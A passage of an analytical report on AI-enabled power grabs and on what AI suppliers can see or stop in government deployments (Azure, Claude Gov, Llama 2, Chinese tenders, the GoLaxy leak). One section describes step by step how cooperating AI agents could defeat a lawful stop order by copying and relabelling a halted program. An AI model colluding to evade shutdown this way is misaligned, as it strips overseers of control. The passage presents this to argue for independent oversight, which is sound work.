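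In the minister's case the auditors would at least have a suspect. They should insist on seeing the training data, because Lamerton and Roger got much better results with it. Davidson and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which teams with the training data found a model's hidden objective and a team that could only talk to the model did not. The developer of a closed model might refuse to hand over weights and data to protect trade secrets. A ministry with a local model has the weights on its own servers, so the auditors don't need a company's permission, but the minister can refuse on grounds of national security or delete the data.

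Oversight bodies need a way to stop the system as well as inspect it. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) shows how AI agents that look safe individually can together defeat a stop order. In the paper's model, civilian authorities have lawfully halted a dangerous AI program, and five agents manage the computers it ran on. One agent schedules work, one restarts interrupted programs, and the others handle planning, cyber defence and identity checks. Different offices have approved the agents' emergency powers.

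No agent can break the stop order alone. However, the scheduling agent can classify the program as critical and make a standby copy. The restarting agent can then run that copy, because the order covers only copies that existed when the authorities issued it. Alternatively, the planning agent can mark the program as critical and the cyber-defence agent can flag the official behind the order as unauthorised, which cancels the order. The restarting agent then runs the original program, while the official's records still show the stop in force.

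Five agents can form 31 different groups. The first route needs only the scheduling and restarting agents, so the 8 groups that include both can use it. The second route adds 2 groups that lack the scheduling agent, so 10 of the 31 can defeat the order. Checking each agent on its own, starting from the normal state, would find none of these 10 groups.

Sahoo and Shenk worked this out by hand for one invented system and do not claim that real agents would behave this way, but their practical advice is still sound. Civilian authorities need a way to see and stop military AI that doesn't rely on the same login system, network, staff or supplier as the AI, and they can build one without the model developer's help. If the minister's office controls the login system, a parliamentary committee with a legal right to stop the software could find that its order has no effect.

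### Does open release help or hinder a plotter?

Supporters of open models have a good argument against exclusive access. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) objects that a handful of private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who may work with the best AI. If everyone can download a strong model, a president's opponents can get the same strategic advice as the president. Davidson and colleagues largely agree about strategic abilities. They want developers to share these and general-purpose skills with the public wherever possible, but keep military research and the most dangerous hacking tools more restricted.

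Equal access to a model does not give people equal power, though. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* points out that an actor can gain a lopsided advantage by combining AI with something else, such as when a government uses AI together with its security apparatus to repress its citizens. The defence minister has personnel files, soldiers and control of the army's software, while an opposition party with the same model has none of these. Open release therefore helps most against someone whose only advantage is better AI, such as the head of an AI company, and least against someone who already commands an army.

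In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) suggests a way to spread access without releasing weights. Companies would have to sell outsiders any model they use internally and train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and a third party would check both. Customers could get the best models through the companies' own services, so the companies would still have logs of how the models were used. The weakness is that the companies could still cut people off, which is one of the things open release is supposed to prevent.

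Serious plotters may still need closed models, because the best ones remain closed, but this depends on their plan. The minister can draft decrees and summarise personnel files with a model a few months behind the best. Hacking an army's weapons or secretly designing new ones would be far more demanding, and even a short lag could matter, especially once AI can do AI research by itself. *AI-Enabled Coups* includes an estimate by Davidson of a 40% chance that better software alone would then produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months. If that happened, an open-weight model four months behind would be a very poor substitute for the best closed one.

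In 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release and first gave the model to selected partners through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* distinguishes between the risk posed by such a model's abilities and the risk posed by control over which institutions get access. Restricting release reduces the first risk for a while, because a plotter without access still has to recruit skilled hackers, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plot. But if open-weight models later reach the same level, plotters could use them in place of those hackers without any developer knowing, so defenders would have only until then to repair their systems.

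Restricting a model's release may also create the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. *the coup that arrived early* makes this criticism of Glasswing, and says that their 2025 report offers no clear way to tell a responsible restricted release from a dangerous concentration of access. The criticism is only partly fair, because Davidson and colleagues specifically recommend giving powerful hacking tools to the defenders of critical systems before anyone else, which is roughly what Glasswing did. They also want several independent parties to monitor how the defenders use the tools. By that standard, the important question about Glasswing is who besides Anthropic could check how the partners were using Mythos. The report does not say how many independent parties would be enough or who should choose them.

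In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) argues that taking hard power is much more difficult than many AI safety researchers suggest. He is writing about rogue AI acting against governments, and such an AI would have to gain military force from nothing. His argument is therefore more persuasive against the scenario of a company secretly building a drone army than against a defence minister's plan, because the minister already has lawful command of an army and mainly needs it not to resist.

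### When the company or the government is part of the plot

A developer's logs are little use if the developer is plotting the coup. Davidson and colleagues expect that chief executives could demand unmonitored access to the strongest models, perhaps claiming that this would make them more productive or reduce the company's legal risks. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden loyalties and backdoors, rates insider threats as "moderately likely" and notes that insiders already know where a company's monitoring has gaps. It adds that executives could face unprecedented temptation during a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

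The usual proposal is to protect the logs from the company's leaders. Davidson and colleagues recommend requiring several people's permission to use a model without safeguards, splitting development between teams, and giving outside auditors enough access to check what the company tells them. These measures would make abuse harder, but they work only while the company employs enough people to share the duties. If AI replaces most of the staff, a chief executive and one loyal colleague could hold all the necessary permissions.

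How much the loss of developers' view matters depends on who is likely to attempt a coup. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Company leaders acting without one account for only about 8%, mainly because their own government could notice them becoming too powerful and stop them. These numbers rest largely on gut feeling, but the reasoning is plausible. One of the two most likely routes is a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. The company would then have complete logs, but neither partner would want to share them.

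A head of government might also order a company to turn off monitoring. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose, but they reply that a government cannot change a contract by itself, that other powerful people would resist losing influence, and that many leaders would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. The last point is probably the strongest, because a president who has to fight a company, a court and a legislature before planning can begin may never start.

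In late 2026, the United States had few public mechanisms to support those replies. On September 29, the heads of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment on AI safety at the White House. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. If a president told a company to stop monitoring a ministry, the commitment would not require the company to tell anyone outside.

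An order to an AI company to turn off its monitoring would itself be evidence. Lawyers would have to read it, engineers would have to carry it out, and some of them might resign or go to the press, as officials did in 1973. A minister who runs a local model doesn't have to give that order, because no company is monitoring the model and no employees are there to question how it is used.

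## Three government deployments and what each supplier could see

When a government runs a closed model on a classified network, the supplier may never have had a view of its use, so the government may not need to order it to stop monitoring. Three government deployments show how a supplier can lose its view in stages. Microsoft stored data for an Israeli intelligence unit, Anthropic supplied Claude to the US military, and the US government's personnel office used Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. None of these is a proven power grab, but an official planning one could use the same arrangements, and the suppliers would see no more than they did here.

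### Intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's cloud

In August 2025 *The Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation into Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), they reported that the unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store and process vast quantities of phone calls intercepted from Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

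*The Guardian* published its article on August 6, and Microsoft announced a review on August 15. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on September 25 in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers* quotes Smith as saying that Microsoft's reviewers worked from the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open the ministry's files. The company's records supported parts of the story. According to Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*, they showed how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services.

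Storage figures cannot show what a customer is storing. A hospital's archive of scans and an army's archive of phone calls may take up the same space and cost the same. The press supplied that information. Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud* quotes Smith acknowledging that some of *The Guardian*'s sources "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments."

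Microsoft presumably had the storage figures from its billing system long before August, but they became evidence of surveillance only when reporters explained what the storage was for.

Microsoft cut off the services 50 days after the article appeared, which was probably too late to deprive the unit of its recordings. GeekWire, citing a follow-up report in *The Guardian*, says Unit 8200 seemed to have moved the data out of the country within days of the article. Sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's questions, so the destination remains unconfirmed.

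The delay is understandable, because a company should check an accusation before it cuts off a customer. But when the accusation is public, the customer learns of it too, and can copy files to a competitor much faster than the company can finish a review. The unit still lost the specific storage and AI services that Microsoft disabled. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and other groups wanted Microsoft to suspend all business contributing to abuses by Israeli government bodies.

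If Unit 8200 had kept the calls in its own data centre, Microsoft would have had no storage records and nothing to disable. Some of the reporting could still have been done, since it relied partly on people outside Microsoft, but the public would not have had confirmation from a company with little reason to make false claims about its own customer. The surveillance was already under way when the story appeared, so neither the press nor Microsoft gave an early warning.

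### Claude on classified networks

Anthropic could see even less of what the US military did with Claude. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive describes Claude as the first frontier model on the US government's classified networks and lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among its uses (Amodei, 2026).

Since March 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used special versions of Claude, called Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a limited monitor in Claude Gov that gives prompts a risk score. Unlike the safeguards on commercial Claude, the monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts.

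Anthropic also had a usage policy for the military that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The policy was only a contract term, and Anthropic had no technical way to detect or stop an officer who broke it.

The company also could not turn the model off. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a related case, says the company has "no back door or remote kill switch" once a model is inside a secure government system. Nor can Anthropic change a model after the Pentagon installs it. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they approve it. Anthropic had reason to describe its control as limited in a lawsuit, but the government's lawyer did not dispute the point at a hearing, according to S&P Global, and the court later treated it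 as undisputed.

Anthropic could still influence the model's behavior through training. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for the CDC's work. Such refusals can persist inside a sealed network because they are part of the model. The Pentagon would presumably have to ask Anthropic for a new version to remove one.

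The risk scores could also form part of an audit trail, and an inspector general or a congressional committee with the right clearances could ask for them. But the Pentagon controls the scores, and an investigator would need to know that they exist and that nobody had deleted them.

### What Amodei knew about the Minab strike

On February 28, 2026, a missile struck an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. The US military hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with the help of an AI platform that runs Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026).

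In June, Amodei told a Bloomberg interviewer that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026) describes this as part of a wider knowledge gap among executives who sell AI to the US military. His answer fits what Anthropic had told the courts in April. Anthropic could not check because it had no access to the prompts.

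Amodei nevertheless said that the strike had not crossed Anthropic's red lines because, as Amnesty International USA quotes him, "a human made that final call, not Claude." He may well be right, but he could not have known this from Anthropic's own records. On a sealed network, a supplier has to rely on the customer or the press to learn whether the customer kept to the contract.

Human approval can also mean very different things. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. Many officers could have worked in parallel and examined each target carefully, or a few could have approved long lists that software had prepared. The military holds the prompts and platform logs that might show which happened.

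In June the Pentagon had still not released its investigation, so the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would limit Secretary of War Pete Hegseth's travel funds until he released it. Congress can put this kind of pressure on a department whichever model the department uses, even one with no supplier. But the committee acted more than three months after the strike, and a committee whose majority supported the secretary might not have tried this.

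### Llama 2 and the "Fork in the Road" replies

In late January 2025 the Trump administration sent federal workers the "Fork in the Road" email, which offered them a deferred resignation. Affiliates of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human-resources agency, "tested and used" Llama 2 to review and classify the replies, according to internal materials seen by *WIRED*. beSpacific's *DOGE Used a Meta AI Model to Review Emails From Federal Workers* quotes the *WIRED* report.

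The evidence that DOGE used Llama 2 is good, since it comes from inside the agency. The evidence that the model ran locally is weaker. Mezha's *DOGE used Meta AI instead of Grok to analyze government officials' letters*, a Ukrainian summary of the *WIRED* report, describes a local installation that sent no data over the internet. This is plausible, because an agency has good reasons to keep personnel emails on its own machines, but a configuration file or a named official would be stronger evidence than a summary.

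Fast Feed's *DOGE Used a Meta AI Model to Review Emails From Federal Workers* reports that the model had an ordinary task, sorting the emails so that officials could count how many people had accepted the offer. Workers could accept by replying with the word "resign", which a simple text search would find. A language model would be more useful for longer replies, such as questions, conditions and complaints.

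A model that can tell an acceptance from a complaint can also pick out the angriest complaints and list who wrote them. An official would only have to change the instructions, and Meta could not have noticed. There is no evidence that anyone at OPM did this. According to ITC.ua, some employees suspected that DOGE had reused the code on the weekly emails in which workers had to list their achievements, but there is no evidence that it ran Llama 2 on them.

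A separate report, Fortune (2025), explains why workers worried. It describes a Reuters story, based on accounts from two unnamed people, that DOGE was using AI to look for anti-Trump sentiment in workers' communications and that the Environmental Protection Agency already had the technology. DOGE did not respond to *Fortune*'s request for comment. The report does not concern the Llama 2 system at OPM, so it is not evidence that the system was used as a loyalty test.

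Congress had little information. A letter to the administration from the Office of Rep. Beyer cited press reports in raising concerns about DOGE's use of AI on federal workers' emails. In the Azure case, Microsoft could at least check the reporters' claims against its own records, but with a local model at OPM, only OPM and DOGE have records to check.

### Where content, volume and control disappear

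These cases suggest that local deployment is the far end of a range. The table adds the ordinary commercial Claude service for comparison.

| | Commercial Claude | Unit 8200 on Azure | Claude Gov on a classified network | Llama 2 at OPM, if run locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier read the content? | Usually, for a limited time | No, because of its privacy commitments | No | No |
| Can it see how much the customer uses? | Yes | Yes | Perhaps a rough total, from payments | No |
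| Can it stop the service? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Can it withhold the next version? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by withholding it from everyone |

Suppliers lose sight of users' content before anything else. Microsoft did not see this content on Azure because it had promised not to look at it, a term it could change in its next contract. On a classified network, Anthropic can see content only if the Pentagon gives it access.

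The supplier may still see how much its AI is used after it can no longer see what it is used for, because it has to bill the customer. Usage volume is weak evidence on its own, but it can corroborate a leak, as it did for Microsoft. If a personnel ministry's use of AI suddenly rose tenfold before an election, a supplier would have a reason to ask questions even if it couldn't read any of the content. On a sealed network, the customer may pay under a fixed contract or through a contractor, which would hide such a rise.

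A supplier can no longer stop the service once the customer has its own working copy, though a supplier of closed models can still refuse to provide the next version. That refusal matters more the longer the customer needs the model. The operators of a surveillance programme that lasts for years will eventually want an upgrade, while plotters who need a model for six weeks can finish with the one they have.

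A closed model on a sealed network is therefore almost as opaque to its developer as a local one. But the developer knows who the customer is and has signed a contract with it or its contractor. It may also hear things from the contractor's staff, and in the Pentagon's case one such conversation became part of a national-security dispute.

### The Pentagon's case against supplier limits

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began negotiating over a new military AI platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

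On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk.

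The Pentagon has a serious argument, because elected leaders and their appointees, not company executives, are responsible for military decisions, and a commander in the middle of an operation needs to know that a tool will work. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Anthropic denies that it ever asked for an approval role, and it offered contract language that disclaimed any veto. If Michael's account is right, those calls would have been a very bad way to run a war, though they would also have been Anthropic's only live view of the military's most sensitive uses.

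Secrecy is another good reason to keep suppliers off classified networks. Prompts there can contain targets and the names of sources, and each additional reader could leak them. In a March filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the government called Anthropic's access to its "technical and operational warfighting infrastructure" an unacceptable risk. It also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its model before or during operations.

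The fear that Anthropic could sabotage an operation in progress lost its basis once the government stopped disputing that the company had no access to deployed models. The government then relied more on what Anthropic might do later. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). This argument is better because the Pentagon will want newer models, Anthropic trains them, and nobody can inspect a large model fully enough to predict how it will behave in every situation.

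Anthropic replied that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it and can decline to install it, and that a real saboteur would have quietly signed the contract. The government's own conduct supports Anthropic. Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" the day after Hegseth's formal determination. The Pentagon also planned to keep using Claude in military systems for up to six months, which is hard to explain if it suspected Anthropic of sabotage.

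Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency may lawfully hold many separate pieces of information about a person, but nobody has the time to combine them for millions of people. A model could do that cheaply. If the contract permits every lawful use, the only limits are laws written before this was practical, and the agency's own lawyers will usually interpret them first.

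The government is probably right that a supplier should not approve operations or read war plans, but this objection does not rule out other reviewers outside the chain of command. An inspector general could examine Claude Gov's risk scores without giving Anthropic access to any prompts. Hegseth's designation removed the supplier without providing another reviewer.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company. The law in that case concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a national-security system. Lin found no reasonable basis to think Anthropic would do so and concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

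In September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the government under a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this law also covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority decided that the law doesn't require the supplier to have a bad motive, because the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The judges accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude by training each new version, and noted that the Pentagon can't keep using systems "trapped in amber".

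The majority's reasoning could make it harder for AI companies to restrain governments. The majority treated a supplier's control over training as a possible security risk, but training a model to refuse certain requests is one of the few safeguards that can survive on a sealed network. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A company that insisted on contract terms against helping with a coup might face the same choice.

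The ruling may not last. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

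Even if Anthropic wins, the dispute may discourage suppliers from asking questions. Michael's memorandum cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny, press reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with the contractor, Palantir, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it. The Pentagon still treated the question as a reason to distrust Anthropic. A supplier on a sealed network has no logs to read, so it can learn about misuse mainly by asking, and other suppliers now know that asking may lead the Pentagon to distrust them.

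### How much leverage does a supplier have?

When Microsoft withdrew services from the Israeli government, Israel could take its data elsewhere but had few ways to punish an American company. Anthropic refused a request from its own government, which could cancel its contracts, tell other contractors to drop it and threaten to compel its cooperation. Trump also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. A supplier is probably least able to resist the government of the country where it is based, unless the courts protect it.

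Anthropic's best source of leverage is a model the government can't get anywhere else. In April, while the designations were in dispute, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its powerful hacking model. News reports cited in Lin's order say that the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying it around the same time. The government's interest in Mythos seems to have mattered more than the usage policy. This leverage lasts only while competitors remain behind, and a competitor willing to accept the government's terms can end it sooner.

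Hegseth had told Amodei that there were many other vendors. OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon at about the time Anthropic lost its place as a supplier. The deal would replace one supplier of closed models with another, but it does not show whether the Pentagon also considered or adopted open-weight models for the work Claude had been doing.

An open-weight model would meet several of the Pentagon's objections, since no supplier could change the military's copy or insist that it keep refusing certain requests. But nobody would fully understand the model, and it would still have whatever biases the original developer had put there. The Pentagon would also have to accept a less capable model, especially if it avoided the leading Chinese ones.

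For the public, the greater loss would be that no such dispute took place. The Pentagon had to ask Anthropic to drop its two restrictions, and Anthropic could refuse and sue. The lawsuits put Michael's memorandum, parts of the negotiators' emails and a description of Claude Gov's monitoring into public court files. If the Pentagon had downloaded an open-weight model in 2025, it would not have needed to ask anyone to drop restrictions.

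## Purchase notices and leaked files as evidence of AI-assisted repression

A government can run an open-weight model without the developer's permission, but it often needs a contractor to install the model and connect it to government data. In China, the army and local police forces advertise much of this work for bids. Researchers have found notices in which the army asks for DeepSeek by name. If the army ran the model on its own machines, the company could not have seen that use in its logs. Leaked files from two Chinese companies, GoLaxy and Geedge Networks, have since revealed more about what such systems are for.

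### Searching the notices

A public body that wants to buy something publishes a purchase notice, or tender, which includes a specification and often a budget and deadline. A later notice may name the winning company. Researchers download notices in bulk, search them for revealing words, read the specifications that match, and look up the winners.

Researchers used purchase notices to study state surveillance before today's language models existed. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed about 76,000 notices and related documents on surveillance technology, going back to 2004. ChinaFile included only buyers with a direct role in monitoring citizens, such as local police bureaus, and the offices that oversee them, so its data don't cover other agencies.

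Searching for officials' own jargon can show whom a surveillance system is meant to target. According to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026), the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), an American research group, reviewed 346,298 records from Hong Kong, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang. It used search terms such as "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm". The Han are China's ethnic majority, so a buyer who writes this into a specification is asking for a system that picks out ethnic minorities.

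A recent variation is to search procurement notices for the name of an AI model. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, found dozens of documents over six months on a People's Liberation Army (PLA) procurement website that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The site posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months, so even 90 matches would be one notice in 50,000.

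A search for "DeepSeek" misses every notice that describes a task and leaves the choice of model to the contractor. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) searched more broadly. They used a list of AI keywords and a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which judged whether each army notice was related to AI and translated it. They then read a large subset themselves, referring back to the Chinese text. This gave them more than 9,000 notices from 2023 and 2024, but their definition covers robots, autonomous vehicles and data collection, so most of the notices may have nothing to do with language models.

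### DeepSeek in the army and the police

The army's own purchase notices are good evidence that it wanted DeepSeek's models. Probasco and colleagues found requests for them in data ending in December 2024, a month before the release of DeepSeek-R1 made the company famous. Cheung and Lau found that the requests continued in 2025 and that private firms won most of the contracts. One of the biggest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which builds its computers mainly around Huawei chips and is eligible for classified projects.

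Some of the CSET notices concern controlling people. In one, the army asked for portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet. In another, it wanted an AI tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people, including their posts on WeChat, Douyin and Weibo and their use of VPNs. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether those people were the army's own staff or civilians, and they do not link these requests to DeepSeek.

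The evidence about the police is weaker. According to Cheung and Lau, police forces are trying out DeepSeek to combine case data, write incident reports and advise officers on the ground. Most of these uses are still pilots, and officers mostly use DeepSeek for basic tasks such as drafting documents. This part of the study relies on Chinese policing and security journals and on Minxin Pei's 2024 book *The Sentinel State*. The journal articles are partly arguments for what DeepSeek could do, and the book was published too early to cover DeepSeek in much detail. This account of limited use is still believable, because it fits what the ChatGPT user linked to Chinese police wrote. That user said only that teams in the province had "experimented" with DeepSeek-R1 and two other models.

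Police tenders show a broader move towards AI. *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, 2026), a *Financial Times* report, draws on 12 of these tenders and interviews with people familiar with the contracts. Local governments are buying cameras and software that can flag unusual behaviour. Language models built into the latest products from Hikvision, China's biggest maker of surveillance cameras, let an officer type "a woman wearing a red hat" and get the matching footage.

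Much of the processing happens in the camera or on a server nearby, so a model's developer would see none of it, and a cloud company would see less than before. Some police forces keep their old cameras and replace only the servers that collect the footage, a change passers-by can't notice. Olcott does not say which language models the devices contain. Neither Olcott nor Cheung and Lau cite a police tender that names DeepSeek, so purchase records have not yet confirmed what the ChatGPT user wrote.

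### What a tender proves

One of the 12 tenders came from Yaodu, a town in Sichuan province. It set aside 900,000 yuan (about $132,000) for 175 high-definition cameras with an "intelligent video analysis system" that detects abnormal behaviour and raises an alert. Officials have little reason to invent such details, since they need companies to make realistic bids. An award notice would add the supplier and a date.

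The tender can't show that anyone installed the cameras, that the software works, or what the police do when they get an alert. It also doesn't specify what counts as abnormal. The new systems are trained to flag people who linger by bridges and may be suicidal, as well as growing crowds. An officer could use a crowd alert to prevent a crush or to break up a protest.

Even a signed contract may not be carried out. In 2024, Hikvision announced that it was pulling out of five contracts in Xinjiang, a decision that a person with direct knowledge attributed to payment problems. Probasco and colleagues say that the purchase notices they studied do not show whether the army got anything it could use. Many of the budgets were small, which suggests that the purchases were experiments.

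The winner's name can also mislead. Distributors, not Hikvision, bid for the contracts Olcott describes, so a list of winning companies might not mention Hikvision. The police in Datong had filled their specification with Hikvision products, so researchers need to read the specifications as well as the awards.

Budgets can be used to check claims about scale. The 12 budgets ranged from just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district. If each of China's roughly 2,800 county-level districts spent 10 million, the total would be 28 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the 300 billion that analysts estimate the first generation of equipment cost. Twelve tenders are a small sample, but Olcott is probably right that the authorities are adding AI to the existing network rather than rebuilding it.

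Researchers need more than purchase notices to learn whether a system works and on whom it is used. Turquoise Roof's *Weaponising Big Data* combines notices with other evidence from Tibet. Its researchers ran the Android and Windows versions of an app that the authorities had presented as fraud prevention, and found that the data it collected could go well beyond fraud. The app and a Tibetan refugee's account provided evidence of actual use, while the purchase notices helped the researchers study a separate police data platform.

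### How early a tender gives warning

Many of the army's notices required the contractor to finish within three to six months of signing. Anyone who read such a notice on the day it appeared would have had at least three months' warning, plus the bidding period, before delivery was due. The published accounts of the police tenders give no comparable schedule.

The public got much less warning, because the studies came out later.

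| Study | Period of the records | Published | Time since the newest record |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaFile | 2004 to mid-May 2020 | October 2020 | About 5 months |
| Probasco and colleagues | January 2023 to December 2024 | February 2026 | About 13 months |
| Cheung and Lau | The six months before publication | October 2025 | Less than 6 months |
| C4ADS | December 2013 to January 2026 | By late October 2026 | About 9 months |

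Even the newest six-month project in the CSET data was due to finish before the study appeared, unless its contract took more than seven months to sign. Cheung and Lau published soon enough to describe some projects that contractors were probably still working on. An organisation that checked the army's website every day could report projects even sooner, and machine translation makes this cheap.

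However, a tender gives warning of a capability without showing when it will be used. A police force might use a new system against dissidents the day it arrives, or leave it switched off because nobody has paid for maintenance. A tender would have been little help in predicting a campaign like the one against Sanae Takaichi, which the operators planned in October 2025 and launched within weeks.

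Some local deployments will produce no tender. DeepSeek's weights are free, so a police unit that already has a good technician and a suitable computer doesn't need to buy anything. The experiments the ChatGPT user described may have started this way. A private network like CopyCop also has no duty to publish notices of its purchases.

### What the GoLaxy files showed

GoLaxy is a Beijing company, founded by the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, that monitors public opinion on social media for Chinese businesses and government bodies. In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to 399 pages of what looked like GoLaxy's internal documents. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes how he pasted pieces of the Chinese text into a language model to find out what the documents were, then took them to Brett Benson, a Mandarin-speaking political scientist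 at Vanderbilt, who was at first very sceptical.

A GoLaxy employee unhappy with wages and working conditions seems to have leaked the documents, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). The documents describe how GoLaxy collected posts, including 1.8 million WeChat articles a day and four million posts from X, and used them to build and refine profiles of individuals. The company claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress and to track more than 2,000 other American public figures. When China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, GoLaxy identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts and spread messages that played down opposition to the law.

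In the documents, GoLaxy also advertises a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, which supposedly follows a political debate, writes suitable replies and sends them to the right people. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for profiling, because GoLaxy was describing its own product and *The New York Times* could not tell from the files whether the company had used GoPro to write and spread propaganda automatically. One campaign described in the files used older methods. During China's Covid lockdowns, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to amplify Elon Musk's praise of Chinese policy, with little apparent effect. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a study of the Chinese companies that monitor and steer public opinion, concludes that fully autonomous systems still seem to be largely in testing and that most products depend on human operators.

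GoLaxy called the reporting misinformation and denied building a bot network. But former US officials told *The New York Times* that American spy agencies had information confirming the company's work with Chinese intelligence. GoLaxy began deleting material from its website after reporters asked for comment. *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (Defense One, 2025) reports that one deleted post showed the company had pitched AI tools to senior police and security officials. Investigators could preserve such evidence by saving a company's website before contacting it.

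It is less clear which AI model GoLaxy used. The Record says that DeepSeek powered the fake personas, whereas The New York Times, citing GoLaxy's website, says that the company used DeepSeek on its public-facing platform. Most of the documents with dates are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, so the older documents must describe other technology. GoLaxy probably added DeepSeek later, as Ohlberg finds other companies in the industry have done. These accounts do not show whether GoLaxy ran the model on its own servers.

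*The New York Times* reported on the files in August 2025, too late to warn anyone in Hong Kong or Taiwan. The Hong Kong campaign had taken place about five years earlier. In December 2023, about 20 months before the report, GoLaxy had recommended messages for exploiting divisions in Taiwan before the January 2024 presidential election.

### What the Geedge files showed

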